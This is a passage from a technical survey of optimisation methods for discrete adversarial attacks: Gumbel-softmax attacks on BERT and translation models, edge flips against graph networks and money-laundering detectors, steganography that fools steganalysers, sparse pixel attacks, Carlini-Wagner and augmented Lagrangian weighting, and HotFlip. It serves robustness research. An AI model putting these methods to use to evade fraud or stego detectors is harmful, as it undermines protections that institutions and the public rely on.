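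Optimising a distribution lets the attacker keep sampling from it. Guo and colleagues optimised distributions against GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 draws from each on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels. On Yelp, this cut BERT's accuracy to 2.6 per cent with an average of 43 queries. BERT-Attack, which builds a sentence by testing word replacements directly, cut it to 5.1 per cent with 273 queries. The 43 queries exclude the optimisation against GPT-2, which requires full access to that model.

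The method can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. It also needs about a million variables for a 20-token sentence on GPT-2, even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

### Training a network to choose, and attacking translation

Guo and colleagues solve a new optimisation problem for every sentence. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used the same relaxation, Gumbel-softmax, to train a network that attacks any sentence in one pass. Its Gumbel Attack learns two distributions, one over the positions to change and one over the replacement words. It uses Gumbel-softmax only in training. When the attack runs, it takes the top-ranked positions and the top-ranked word for each, so there are no random samples to choose between.

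This made the Gumbel Attack the fastest method in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but their Greedy Attack, which tests real replacements one at a time, did better on all three data sets. On film reviews with two words changed, the Greedy Attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 75 per cent and the Gumbel Attack by 25 per cent. Training the Gumbel Attack was also noisy. For the replacement words in film reviews, they first had to train on the greedy objective because the Gumbel objective alone varied too much from draw to draw.

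Translation models can fail in many more ways. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used Gumbel-softmax to find inputs that make a translation model produce outputs up to 50 times as long as the input. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) adapted Guo and colleagues' method to make translations worse while keeping the source sentence similar. The attack draws 100 sentences from the final distribution and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

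An attack counts as successful if it cuts the BLEU score by more than half. For translation from English into French and German, the method succeeded on 72 and 73 per cent of sentences with the Marian model, and on 65 and 66 per cent with mBART50. The better of two earlier attacks succeeded on 31 to 39 per cent. Choosing the worst of 100 translations probably accounts for some of the difference. On Marian, generating the 100 samples took 4.75 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.91 seconds for the optimisation.

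### Edge flips as weighted coin tosses

A possible edge flip either happens or doesn't, so a single probability p describes it. The model receives the expected graph, where a missing edge with p = 0.3 has strength 0.3 and an existing edge with the same p has strength 0.7. The attacker then samples a discrete graph by independently deciding whether to flip the edge between each pair of nodes, using that pair's p.

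The budget Δ limits the number of flips, but the optimiser controls only their probabilities, so the attack requires the probabilities to sum to at most Δ. This caps the expected number of flips. Xu and colleagues enforce the constraint with projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, the attack subtracts the same amount from every probability, clipping at 0 and 1, until the sum is at most Δ. With a budget of 2, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 sum to 2.4, so the attack subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

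The expected number of flips is now exactly 2, but individual draws vary:

| Flips in the draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.036 | 0.238 | 0.440 | 0.262 | 0.024 |

About 29 per cent of the draws exceed the budget, and the attacker has to reject them. Rejection also leaves part of the budget unused, because the remaining draws average 1.57 flips instead of 2.

In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoid this by drawing exactly Δ flips without replacement. Their attack corrupts the graph before a model trains on it. The optimisation has no budget constraint, so one optimised set of edge scores works for any budget. Like Xu and colleagues, they repeat the draw several times and keep the most damaging graph.

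Large graphs raise a memory problem because 100,000 nodes form about 5 billion pairs. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues proposed projected randomised block coordinate descent, which optimises a random block of possible flips and replaces the least promising ones with new candidates from time to time. Its memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the size of the graph.

### Results on graph transformers and transaction networks

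Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, used Geisler and colleagues' method to attack five graph transformers, which let every node in a graph draw on information from every other node. They first had to replace the parts of these models that work only with whole edges, such as counts of steps between nodes. They then ran the attack for 125 steps, drew 20 graphs and kept the strongest.

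Foth and colleagues also tested a random search, a control that most of the text experiments lack. It received the same number of model evaluations as the gradient attack and also kept its best result. On Reddit Threads, where the model decides whether a conversation is a discussion, the random search never worked well. The gradient attack brought most models' accuracy close to zero, although only with a budget of up to 80 per cent of the edges. Its success therefore came much more from the learned probabilities than from the extra attempts. With SAN, one of the five models, changes optimised against a simpler network did more damage than changes optimised against SAN itself. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation of SAN may have made the gradients noisy.

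They also attacked fake-news detectors by adding users to the graph of who shared a story. Changing 2 per cent of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs, flipping edges at random was effective even without searching for the best flips, so success there is weaker evidence that the optimiser helps.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) combines the coin toss with softmax. Its graphs represent accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and two accounts can have many payments between them. The attacker redirects payments to new recipients. Each payment has a probability of being redirected, and a softmax over the other accounts gives the probability of each new recipient if it is. For example, if a payment has a 0.4 chance of redirection and the softmax gives three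 candidates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the relaxed payment is split, with 0.6 going to the original recipient and 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 to the candidates.

The attack was tested on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, in which a model looked for 11 patterns associated with money laundering. The model's score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect detector. Redirecting 10 per cent of the payments lowered the average score from 99 to 80 per cent, and the score for detecting loops through five or six accounts fell below 60 per cent. Random redirection with the same budget and sampling procedure did less damage. Models trained on attacked graphs still scored about 88 per cent.

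In a more realistic test, the attacker could redirect only criminal payments, and only to accounts already involved in crime. The attack drew 50 sets of changes, each redirecting exactly as many payments as the budget allowed, and kept the most damaging. The detection score fell by up to a fifth when the attacker could redirect half of the criminal payments, but by less than 5 per cent when the attacker could redirect only one in twenty. Except at the smallest budgets, random redirection again did less damage than the attack, even though it also kept the best of 50 draws.

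### Three options for each pixel

The same approach can produce small whole-number changes to an image. Each pixel value can go down by one level, stay the same or go up by one, and a softmax over three scores gives the respective probabilities p₋, p₀ and p₊. The expected change is p₊ − p₋. The sampled pixel values stay between 0 and 255 if the attacker rules out −1 for values of 0 and +1 for values of 255.

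Sampling can preserve changes that nearest rounding would erase, but it increases the L2 distortion. Carlini and Wagner's average distortion on Inception v3 would be 0.16 of a level per value if spread evenly, so nearest rounding would erase it. Sampling would instead move each value by a full level with probability 0.16, which preserves the average change. But the L2 distortion on the 0-to-1 scale would rise from about 0.32 to 0.81, because fewer full-level changes add up to more squared distance than many small ones.

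This three-way choice is standard in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file. The opponent is a steganalyser, a classifier trained to detect hidden messages. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual framework. The sender assigns a cost ρ₊ to raising each image element by 1 and a cost ρ₋ to lowering it by 1. The elements can be pixels or, in a JPEG file, the frequency coefficients that encode the picture. A coding algorithm then hides the message while keeping the total cost low.

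The sender can make a change likely or unlikely, but the message determines which changes actually happen. A probability distribution is therefore a natural thing to optimise. For a message of a given length, the lowest expected cost comes from:

p₊ = exp(−λρ₊) / (1 + exp(−λρ₊) + exp(−λρ₋))

with the matching formula for p₋. This is a softmax over the scores −λρ₋, 0 and −λρ₊, and the length of the message fixes λ. If both costs are 2 and λ = 1, each change has a probability of about 0.11. Halving the cost of +1 and doubling the cost of −1 gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.01, so the element now almost always moves up if it moves at all.

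Tang and colleagues use this to fool a steganalyser. They compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the image and lower the embedding cost of changes in the direction that helps fool it, but only for as many elements as they need to change its classification. The gradient gives the direction in which to push each element, but not how the classification depends on the costs.

In *Backpack*, Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022) optimise the costs themselves. *Natias* (2024), a later steganography paper, singles out this scheme because it doesn't compute gradients for the input image. The scheme instead uses an approximate gradient through the discrete changes, which Bernard and colleagues had introduced in an earlier paper. Gumbel-softmax can provide such a gradient because its relaxed changes vary smoothly with the scores. For example, if the three options in the table of relaxed draws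 were −1, 0 and +1, the draw at T = 1 would change the element by −0.31 + 0.07 = −0.24.

Bernard and colleagues tested both approaches in a contest between the sender and a growing set of steganalysers. The error rate is the average of the missed-detection and false-alarm rates, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The steganalyser XuNet had an error rate of 7.5 per cent against the original costs. After seven rounds, a newly trained XuNet had an error rate of 22 per cent against Tang and colleagues' approach and 47.6 per cent against Backpack. Because this XuNet was newly trained, Backpack must have done more than exploit weaknesses specific to one fixed network.

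### The expected loss and the loss at the expected input

An attacker can score a distribution by averaging the loss over many sampled inputs, or by averaging the inputs first and computing the loss once. The graph attacks of Xu, Foth, Heijmans and their colleagues take the second approach when they give the model a graph with partial edges. This takes less computation, but the result can differ greatly from the average loss over samples.

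Take three possible edge flips, each with probability 0.5, and suppose the attack works if at least two of them happen. Let the loss be 1.5 minus the number of flips, or zero if that is negative. The expected input has 1.5 flips and a loss of exactly 0, so the attack appears to have succeeded. The real draws look worse:

| Flips in the draw | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
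| 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.375, and half the draws fail. An optimiser that evaluates only the expected input would stop here, even though setting two of the probabilities to 1 would make every draw succeed.

The expected input can also fail to fool the classifier even when every sampled input succeeds. Suppose a pixel moves up or down one level with equal probability, and either change fools the classifier. The expected input is then the original image, which the classifier labels correctly.

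Gumbel-softmax gives a third value, the average loss over relaxed draws. In the example with three edges, each relaxed flip at T = 1 is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average loss is 0.203. This is closer than 0 to the true value of 0.375, but still too low. The average approaches the true value as the temperature falls towards zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their draws may fail even when the optimiser has minimised the relaxed loss, which is why they keep drawing.

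The exact expected loss is an average over discrete inputs, like the relaxed objective in the satisfiability paper, so its relaxation gap is zero if the only restriction is that every option comes from the allowed list. The gap can be nonzero if the attacker computes the loss on blended inputs instead. The usual remedies are to lower the temperature during optimisation or to penalise spread-out distributions.

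The gap can also return if the budget holds only in expectation. Suppose an attack needs two particular edge flips but the budget allows one. Setting both probabilities to 0.5 satisfies the expected budget, and a quarter of the draws fool the model. But those draws all contain two flips, so the attacker has to reject them.

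## Forcing the relaxed solution to become discrete: penalties, annealing and projection

Optimising over blended options can leave a gap between the relaxed and discrete solutions that neither sampling at the end nor rounding to the nearest value closes. Writing about integer programming in general, Wu and Ghanem (2016) argue in *ℓp-Box ADMM* that when rounding is a separate step after optimisation, the rounded solution may break the problem's other constraints and need not be even locally optimal. The alternative is to remove fractional values while the optimiser is still running. If an edge flip of 0.6 has to become 0, the optimiser can then adjust other variables to compensate.

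### Penalties for fractional values

For a variable that must end at 0 or 1, the simplest penalty term is x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when x is a half. The attacker multiplies it by a penalty weight λ and adds it to the objective. For a choice among several options, the usual penalty is the entropy of their weights:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is 0 for a one-hot vector and largest when all the weights are equal. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, while 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.19. A penalty can also push pixel values towards whole levels, for example sin²(πx), which is 0 at every whole number. But this penalty peaks halfway between neighbouring levels, so moving a pixel from 130 to 132 means crossing two peaks.

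A penalty that is too weak leaves the solution fractional. Take the objective (x − 0.4)², which is lowest at 0.4 and has 0 as its best discrete point. With a weight of 0.5 the total is:

(x − 0.4)² + 0.5x(1 − x) = 0.5x² − 0.3x + 0.16

The penalty moves the minimum closer to 0, to 0.3, but the attacker still has to round it. The minimum reaches 0 only when the penalty's weight is at least 0.8.

A penalty that is too strong can send the solution to the wrong end. The objective −x is best at x = 1, and gradient descent gets there from any starting point without help. With a weight of 2 the total becomes:

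−x + 2x(1 − x) = x − 2x²

The slope is 1 − 4x, which is positive below 0.25, so descent from 0.2 ends at 0, where the objective is 0, even though it is −1 at the other end. As the penalty weight grows, the dividing point moves from 0.25 towards 0.5. An extremely strong penalty therefore amounts to rounding the starting point, and the attacker's objective has little effect on the result.

Each example has a range of safe weights. For −x, any weight up to 1 works. For (x − 0.4)², weights from 0.8 to 1.2 work. Above 1.2, descent from a point near 1 gets stuck at 1. A real attack applies one weight to thousands of variables, and there may be no weight that works for all of them.

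Raising the weight gradually helps in both cases, because the objective moves the variable to one side of 0.5 before the penalty makes that hard to reverse. With no penalty, −x pulls the variable upwards, and once it has passed 0.5 no weight can turn it back. In the other example, the solution starts at 0.4, moves to 0.3 when the weight is 0.5, and reaches 0 when the weight is 0.8.

But a gradually increased penalty can push the solution to the wrong side. Suppose an objective falls by 4 per unit until x = 0.4 and then rises by 1 per unit. It equals 1.6 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1, so 1 is the better discrete answer. But the relaxed minimum is at 0.4, and the penalty pushes any value below one half towards 0. The solution stays at 0.4 until the penalty weight reaches 20, then slides to 0, the same answer that nearest rounding gives.

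Wu and Ghanem accept that penalties with rising weights generally converge to binary solutions, but object that each round has to minimise a non-convex function, one with several separate valleys, even if the original objective had only one. The result can therefore depend on the starting point. Stopping early is also a risk. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that penalty methods in general don't guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraints. An attacker using integrality penalties therefore has to check the final values and may still need to round some of them.

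### Lowering the temperature

Annealing changes the function that produces the relaxed values and keeps the objective the same. An attacker can write a binary variable as a sigmoid, x = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏʷ), and increase the steepness k during the search. When w = 0.5, x is 0.62 at k = 1 and 0.993 at k = 10. Dividing the softmax scores by a falling temperature has the same effect for a choice among several options.

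The closer the options' scores are, the further the temperature must fall to separate them. When two scores differ by 0.1, the leading option has a weight of only 0.52 at a temperature of 1 and reaches 0.99 at about 0.022. When they differ by 5, its weight exceeds 0.99 at a temperature of 1. A single schedule therefore settles some choices long before others, and the early ones become hard to revise because their derivatives shrink.

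Steepening a sigmoid does not rule out fractional solutions. In the example with loss (x − 0.4)² and x = sigmoid(kw), the optimiser can hold x at 0.4 for any k by keeping kw at −0.405. At k = 100 this requires w = −0.00405. A step of 0.1 in w would carry x from 0.4 to 0.9999, so an optimiser with steps of that size can't stay at 0.4. Annealing works largely by making fractional values unstable, and when 0 and 1 give similar losses, the direction of the last large step can decide which one x ends up near. Gumbel-softmax differs because its random noise would keep pushing x away from 0.4 at low temperatures.

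### Projection onto the simplex

Projection onto the simplex can set weights to exactly zero, whereas softmax gives every option some weight at any temperature. The attacker takes a gradient step, which may leave the simplex, and then moves to the nearest point in the simplex. As with the budget on edge flips, the projection subtracts the same number θ from every coordinate and sets any negative results to 0, with θ chosen so that the weights sum to 1.

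Suppose a gradient step ends at (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). Subtracting 0.2 from each entry gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.4), and clipping the last entry to 0 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which sums to 1. Softmax of the original vector would give about (0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

The general method for finding θ sorts the coordinates from largest to smallest. For each k, it computes a candidate by adding up the k largest coordinates, subtracting 1 and dividing by k. θ is the candidate for the largest k at which the kth coordinate exceeds the candidate. Here the candidates are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.067. The second coordinate, 0.5, exceeds 0.2, but the third, −0.2, does not exceed 0.067, so θ = 0.2.

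With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the projection can cut the list to a handful of candidates, and a word with zero weight can return if a later gradient step raises its weight enough. The projection reaches a corner only when the largest coordinate exceeds the next by at least 1. It leaves the point (0.7, 0.3, 0) unchanged as a blend of two words, so the attacker needs a penalty or some other method to force a choice between them.

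### Choosing pixels with a binary mask

Sparse image attacks change only a few pixels but may change each of them a lot. The hard part is the discrete choice of which pixels to change. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) warns that using binary quantisation to make a relaxed solution truly sparse will probably destroy the attack. It therefore writes the perturbation as the product of a set of magnitudes and a binary mask that marks where they apply. An L1 penalty on the mask, equal to the sum of its entries, then limits the number of marked pixels without shrinking the changes to them.

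The L1 penalty on the mask approximates the number of changed pixels only if the mask is close to binary. A mask entry of 0.1 with a magnitude of 0.8 changes the pixel by 0.08, exactly as an entry of 1 with a magnitude of 0.08 would, but its L1 penalty is a tenth as large. The optimiser can therefore use fractional entries to reduce the penalty without removing any pixels. *AutoAdversary* (2022) avoids this by keeping the entries approximately binary. It also adapts the penalty weight to the current mask, keeping it relatively large while the mask marks too many pixels and then lowering it to give more priority to fooling the model.

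Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, project to a binary mask at every step instead. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Give every pixel a real-valued score and a candidate change, both random at first.
2. Pass the scores through a sigmoid, set the mask to 1 for the highest-scoring pixels that the budget allows, and set it to 0 elsewhere.
3. Apply the candidate changes to the marked pixels and compute the model's loss.
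4. Move the candidate changes by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and move the scores along their own gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs or the iterations run out.

The model never receives an image that exceeds the budget, so the mask needs no rounding at the end. The sigmoid preserves the order of the pixels' scores, so it affects only the gradients and not which pixels are selected. The projection has no useful derivative, so Zhong and Liu leave it out of the gradient for the scores and use the slope of the sigmoid instead.

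The mask changes only when two scores swap places across the cut-off. With a budget of two pixels and scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.5, raising the third score to 1.15 leaves the mask unchanged because it is still below 1.2. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations and the attack is still failing, the method draws new random scores.

Saturation is another problem. When the scores are extreme, the sigmoid is almost flat and their gradient is tiny. The attack divides this gradient by its length, so even a tiny gradient would produce a full step and push the scores further out. Zhong and Liu therefore skip the update when the gradient's length falls below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

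Changes to the unmarked pixels also don't reach the model, so their exact gradient is zero and they aren't updated. A pixel that later enters the mask therefore does so with an out-of-date change. The alternative, an "unprojected" gradient, updates every pixel because it multiplies by the sigmoid's output instead of the binary mask. Zhong and Liu found that the exact gradient was better at refining a mask and the unprojected one at exploring new masks, so they run the attack with both.

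They report that this is the strongest sparse attack among those that use the model's gradients, but it isn't enough on its own for their robustness tests, so they combine it with an attack that uses no gradients. *SAIF* (2022) also separates the perturbation into a mask and magnitudes, but it lets the mask take values from 0 to 1 within what it calls the k-sparse polytope, whose corners are the binary masks with at most k ones. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which picks the best corner according to the current gradient and moves part of the way there. According to Zhong and Liu, *SAIF* gets stuck in local optima and performs poorly against models trained on adversarial examples.

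All of these methods produce a discrete or nearly discrete mask but leave the magnitudes continuous, so the attacker still has to round the changed pixels to whole levels. Rounding should weaken a sparse attack less than it weakens an L2 attack, since a sparse attack can make large changes to each pixel it selects.

### Splitting the problem between copies

Wu and Ghanem replace the binary condition with two continuous ones. Every coordinate must lie between 0 and 1, and the whole point must lie on a sphere around the centre of that box:

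Σᵢ (xᵢ − ½)² = n/4

With two variables, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its corners, so they meet only at the four binary points. The same holds for any n, because each coordinate in the box is at most ½ from the centre, so the squared distances sum to n/4 only if every coordinate is exactly ½ away. Since (x − ½)² = ¼ − x(1 − x), the sphere condition is equivalent to requiring the penalties x(1 − x) to sum to zero. Imposing this condition as a constraint avoids tuning a penalty weight, but it is no easier to satisfy directly.

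The method therefore keeps three copies of the solution and uses ADMM, the splitting method that Zhao and colleagues used to separate distortion from misclassification. One copy lowers the objective, one stays in the box and one stays on the sphere. Each round updates the copies in turn, then adjusts multipliers that push them together. If the copies become equal, their common value is binary.

If the current solution is (0.9, 0.6), and we leave out the objective and the multipliers for simplicity, the box copy stays where it is and the sphere copy moves straight outwards from the centre to about (1.19, 0.67). With equal weights, the next solution is their average, about (1.04, 0.64). In later rounds the box limits its copy's first coordinate to 1 while the sphere keeps increasing the second, and the solution approaches (1, 1). In the full method the objective influences every round, so it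 can still move a coordinate to the other side of the centre.

For a quadratic objective with linear constraints, Wu and Ghanem prove that the method converges, under mild conditions, to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Because binary points are isolated, every one that satisfies the other constraints also meets these conditions, however bad its objective value. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the answer is binary, and Wu and Ghanem say that they can't guarantee a global optimum. The evidence for the quality of the solutions comes from their experiments in image labelling, graph matching and clustering, where they report beating general-purpose integer solvers on both running time and objective value. The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, so an attacker can't rely on even the convergence result.

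Zhao and colleagues use a simpler split for L0 attacks, which minimise the number of changed values. The copy that controls distortion can be computed exactly. Keeping a change of size δ adds 1 to the objective, while setting it to zero adds (ρ/2)δ², where ρ is the weight that holds the copies together, so every change smaller than √(2/ρ) should be erased. If ρ is 200, the threshold is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 25 grey levels. The other copy is then optimised to fool the classifier while staying close to this sparse one. Because ρ sets the threshold, they keep c fixed here and search over ρ instead.

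The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner reduces the set of changed pixels one batch at a time. It runs their L2 attack, finds the changed pixels that contribute least, freezes them at their original values and repeats with the rest, never unfreezing a pixel. The final set of changed pixels is minimal in that the attack can't shrink it further, but Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a smaller set may exist.

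### The weight between distortion and misclassification

The attacks in this section can have two penalty weights, one for fractional values and another, c, for failing to fool the classifier. An attack can fail if either weight is too small or too large. Carlini and Wagner studied c in detail.

They ran their logit-difference loss on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, though distortion grew at these higher values. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked, so their attack uses binary search to find it. In 70 per cent of cases, the distortion with this choice was within 5 per cent of the best available, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

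A large c need not change the true optimum, but it can make that optimum harder to find. Consider an attack with a single variable d that succeeds when d is at least 1, and minimise d² + c·max(1 − d, 0). For c below 2, the minimum is at d = c/2, so the attack fails. For any c of 2 or more, the minimum is at exactly d = 1. In a network with many coordinates, however, a large c makes early steps follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest, with the distance term having almost no effect, and these steps can lead to a poor local optimum.

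For some losses, the smallest workable c is enormous. One of the seven that Carlini and Wagner tested penalises the amount by which the target label's probability falls short of a half. They tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the average c for this loss was about a million. To make any progress, c must exceed the inverse of the loss's gradient, so that the reduction in loss outweighs the added distance. Probability-based losses have tiny gradients near the original image, so c must be about a million there, but c = 2 would be enough at the closest adversarial example, so no fixed value suits the whole search.

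### Replacing the fixed weight with a multiplier

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) changes the weight during the attack. An augmented Lagrangian method treats misclassification as a constraint with a multiplier μ, which rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it holds. The usual version minimises the objective almost completely before each update of μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow to compete with attacks that take only a few hundred steps, so they update μ at every step.

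Their constraint takes the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, and divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The result, y, is negative when the attack succeeds, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it. The new multiplier is the slope of a penalty function at y, and a second parameter, ρ, controls how sharply that slope changes with y. With both μ and ρ at 1, a failing attack with y = 0.5 gives a new multiplier of 2.125, while a successful one with y = −0.5 gives 0.44.

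Updating μ at every step makes it fluctuate, so the attack averages it with earlier values. If the old value has a weight of 90 per cent, the two cases above give about 1.11 and 0.94 instead. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final L2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack also raises ρ by a fifth if it has not yet found an adversarial example and y has not fallen by at least 5 per cent.

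The results below are for L2 distortion, averaged over three models for each data set. FMN is an attack that exploits the geometry of each norm. APGD is a projected-gradient attack for a fixed distortion budget, so Rony and colleagues ran it at different budgets to find the smallest one that worked.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median L2 | CIFAR-10: forward passes | ImageNet: median L2 | ImageNet: forward passes |
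|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 rounds of 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.57 | 7,248 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 rounds of 10,000 steps | 0.40 | 78,081 | 0.57 | 67,479 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 100 steps | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 | 100 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| APGD with budget search | 0.38 | 5,345 | 0.34 | 6,096 |

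All of these attacks succeeded on more than 99 per cent of images. The augmented Lagrangian attack matched the penalty attack on CIFAR-10 with about one eightieth of the forward passes, and did much better on ImageNet. Running the penalty attack ten times longer didn't help, which suggests that its weaker results on ImageNet were not caused by too few steps. On MNIST the augmented Lagrangian attack always succeeded, while the penalty attack's success rate averaged only 40 per cent, largely because it almost always failed on one of the four models.

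FMN and APGD did about as well, so a multiplier is not the only way to avoid choosing c. The advantage of a multiplier is that the same method works for distances that have no convenient geometry. For one such distance, LPIPS, which is based on a network's internal features, the penalty attack still found closer examples on CIFAR-10 than the augmented Lagrangian one (0.0047 against 0.0060), though it needed more than six times as many forward passes.

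Rony and colleagues treat pixels as real numbers from 0 to 1, so their multiplier replaces c but does nothing about fractional values. Their attack also stops after a fixed number of steps, which can give a misleading result. When Liang and colleagues ran two standard attacks for longer than usual on about 90 images from each of two data sets, the best solution often appeared after the default stopping point. Their own method uses a general constrained solver that reports how much the constraints are violated and how close the search is to a stationary point, so a tester can see whether it finished.

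### What a nearly one-hot solution can lose

Penalties and annealing usually end near a corner of the simplex without reaching it. If the objective changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a property known as Lipschitz continuity, then the final rounding can't do much damage. Let the largest weight be at least 1 − ε. Rounding raises that weight by at most ε and removes at most ε from the others, so the total movement is at most 2ε and:

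|f(relaxed) − f(rounded)| ≤ 2Lε

Weights of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 have ε = 0.04. If L is 10, the objective can change by at most 0.8. An attack on one word therefore still succeeds after rounding if L bounds the change in its margin and the margin is more than 0.8. For a sentence with n such choices the bound becomes 2nLε, so longer inputs need either a larger margin or weights closer to one-hot. However, L is usually unknown for a large network, and a safe estimate may be too large to be useful.

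Chowdhury, Zawad and colleagues (2026), in *PEML*, give this bound for a problem unrelated to attacks. They adapt language models to several tasks at once by learning continuous prompts, which are vectors the model receives alongside its normal input. A small network produces the prompts. To choose the network's operations, the method blends the candidates with softmax weights, adds an entropy penalty, and finally keeps the candidate with the largest weight.

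Their proof wrongly takes L from an assumption about how fast the gradient changes. For f = 100p₁, the gradient is constant, so L would be 0 and the bound would allow no rounding loss, but moving p₁ from 0.96 to 1 changes f by 4. The bound is correct if L instead limits how fast the objective itself changes.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much performance fell when they replaced the blend with a single operation. They used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

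| Method | Final GLUE average | Fall after rounding, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, then the largest weight | 90.1 | 0.7 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 89.2 | 0.6 |
| Straight-through estimator | 88.5 | 1.1 |

A straight-through estimator uses the discrete choice when running the model but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Gumbel-softmax lost slightly less in rounding than plain softmax but still finished almost a point lower, so a small rounding loss does not prove that the discrete solution is good.

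Chowdhury and colleagues credit the entropy penalty for the small loss, but they don't compare runs with and without it. The loss is likely to be larger in an attack, because their method chooses among a short list of operations rather than tens of thousands of words. Their average test score also changes gradually, whereas an attack that minimises distortion has almost no margin, so a small rounding error can make it fail.

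## Searching only among discrete points

An attacker who tests only allowed inputs avoids the rounding loss. Every candidate is already an image that can be saved without changing its pixel values, a sequence of real words, or a graph in which each edge is either present or absent. The attack is finished once a candidate fools the model, and the attack's success rate needs no correction for rounding.

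A step that improves the relaxed objective may also fail to improve the features that remain after sampling and enforcing a budget. *MUGEN* (2026), which alters graph data so that models learn little from it, therefore uses gradient steps only for numerical features and searches directly among valid categories for the rest.

Attackers who can only query a model have another reason to work in whole numbers. Bu and colleagues point out that an attacker who perturbs the network's real-valued input has to know how the classifier normalises pixels. Some classifiers divide by 255 and subtract a half, one version of Inception v3 turns a pixel value i into 2i/255 − 1, and some other models subtract the mean of the training images. Several supposedly query-only attacks call the normaliser directly, which assumes knowledge that such an attacker wouldn't have. An attacker who changes whole pixel values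 needs to know only the file format.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the unrestricted version of HopSkipJumpAttack, an attack designed for images, produced values as high as 247,739 in a categorical feature whose entries should be 0 or 1. A version restricted to valid categories avoided this and took little extra time.

### Ranking changes by their gradient

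A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and testing each one takes a run of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of all of them from one forward pass and one gradient computation. If J is the loss and a replacement changes character a to character b, the estimate is:

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

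Here x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters in the one-hot vector at that position. If the derivatives are 0.2 for the current letter, 1.5 for "P" and 0.9 for "t", changing the letter to "P" should raise the loss by 1.3 and changing it to "t" by 0.7. The method uses the gradient only to rank replacements, so the text never contains a blend of letters.

An insertion shifts the later characters of a word by one place, so HotFlip treats it as a series of replacements and adds up their estimates. It then divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements, so that long shifts don't score higher merely because they change more characters. It handles deletions the same way.

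To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions and extends each by one change at a time. It computes a new gradient at each modified text and scores a sequence of changes by the sum of their estimated effects. With a beam of 10 and up to 20 changes to the 200-character text, this takes about 200 forward passes and as many gradient computations. Testing every replacement at every step would take up to 2.8 million forward passes.

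Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based classifier of news articles using beam search with a beam width of 10, changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of articles, even when success required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label. When success required 50 per cent confidence, the attack changed 4.2 per cent of the characters on average. In one article, the single change from "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news to science and technology.

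Word replacements were much less successful. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two changes, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. This is probably mostly because the strict rules for preserving meaning leave few replacements to search.

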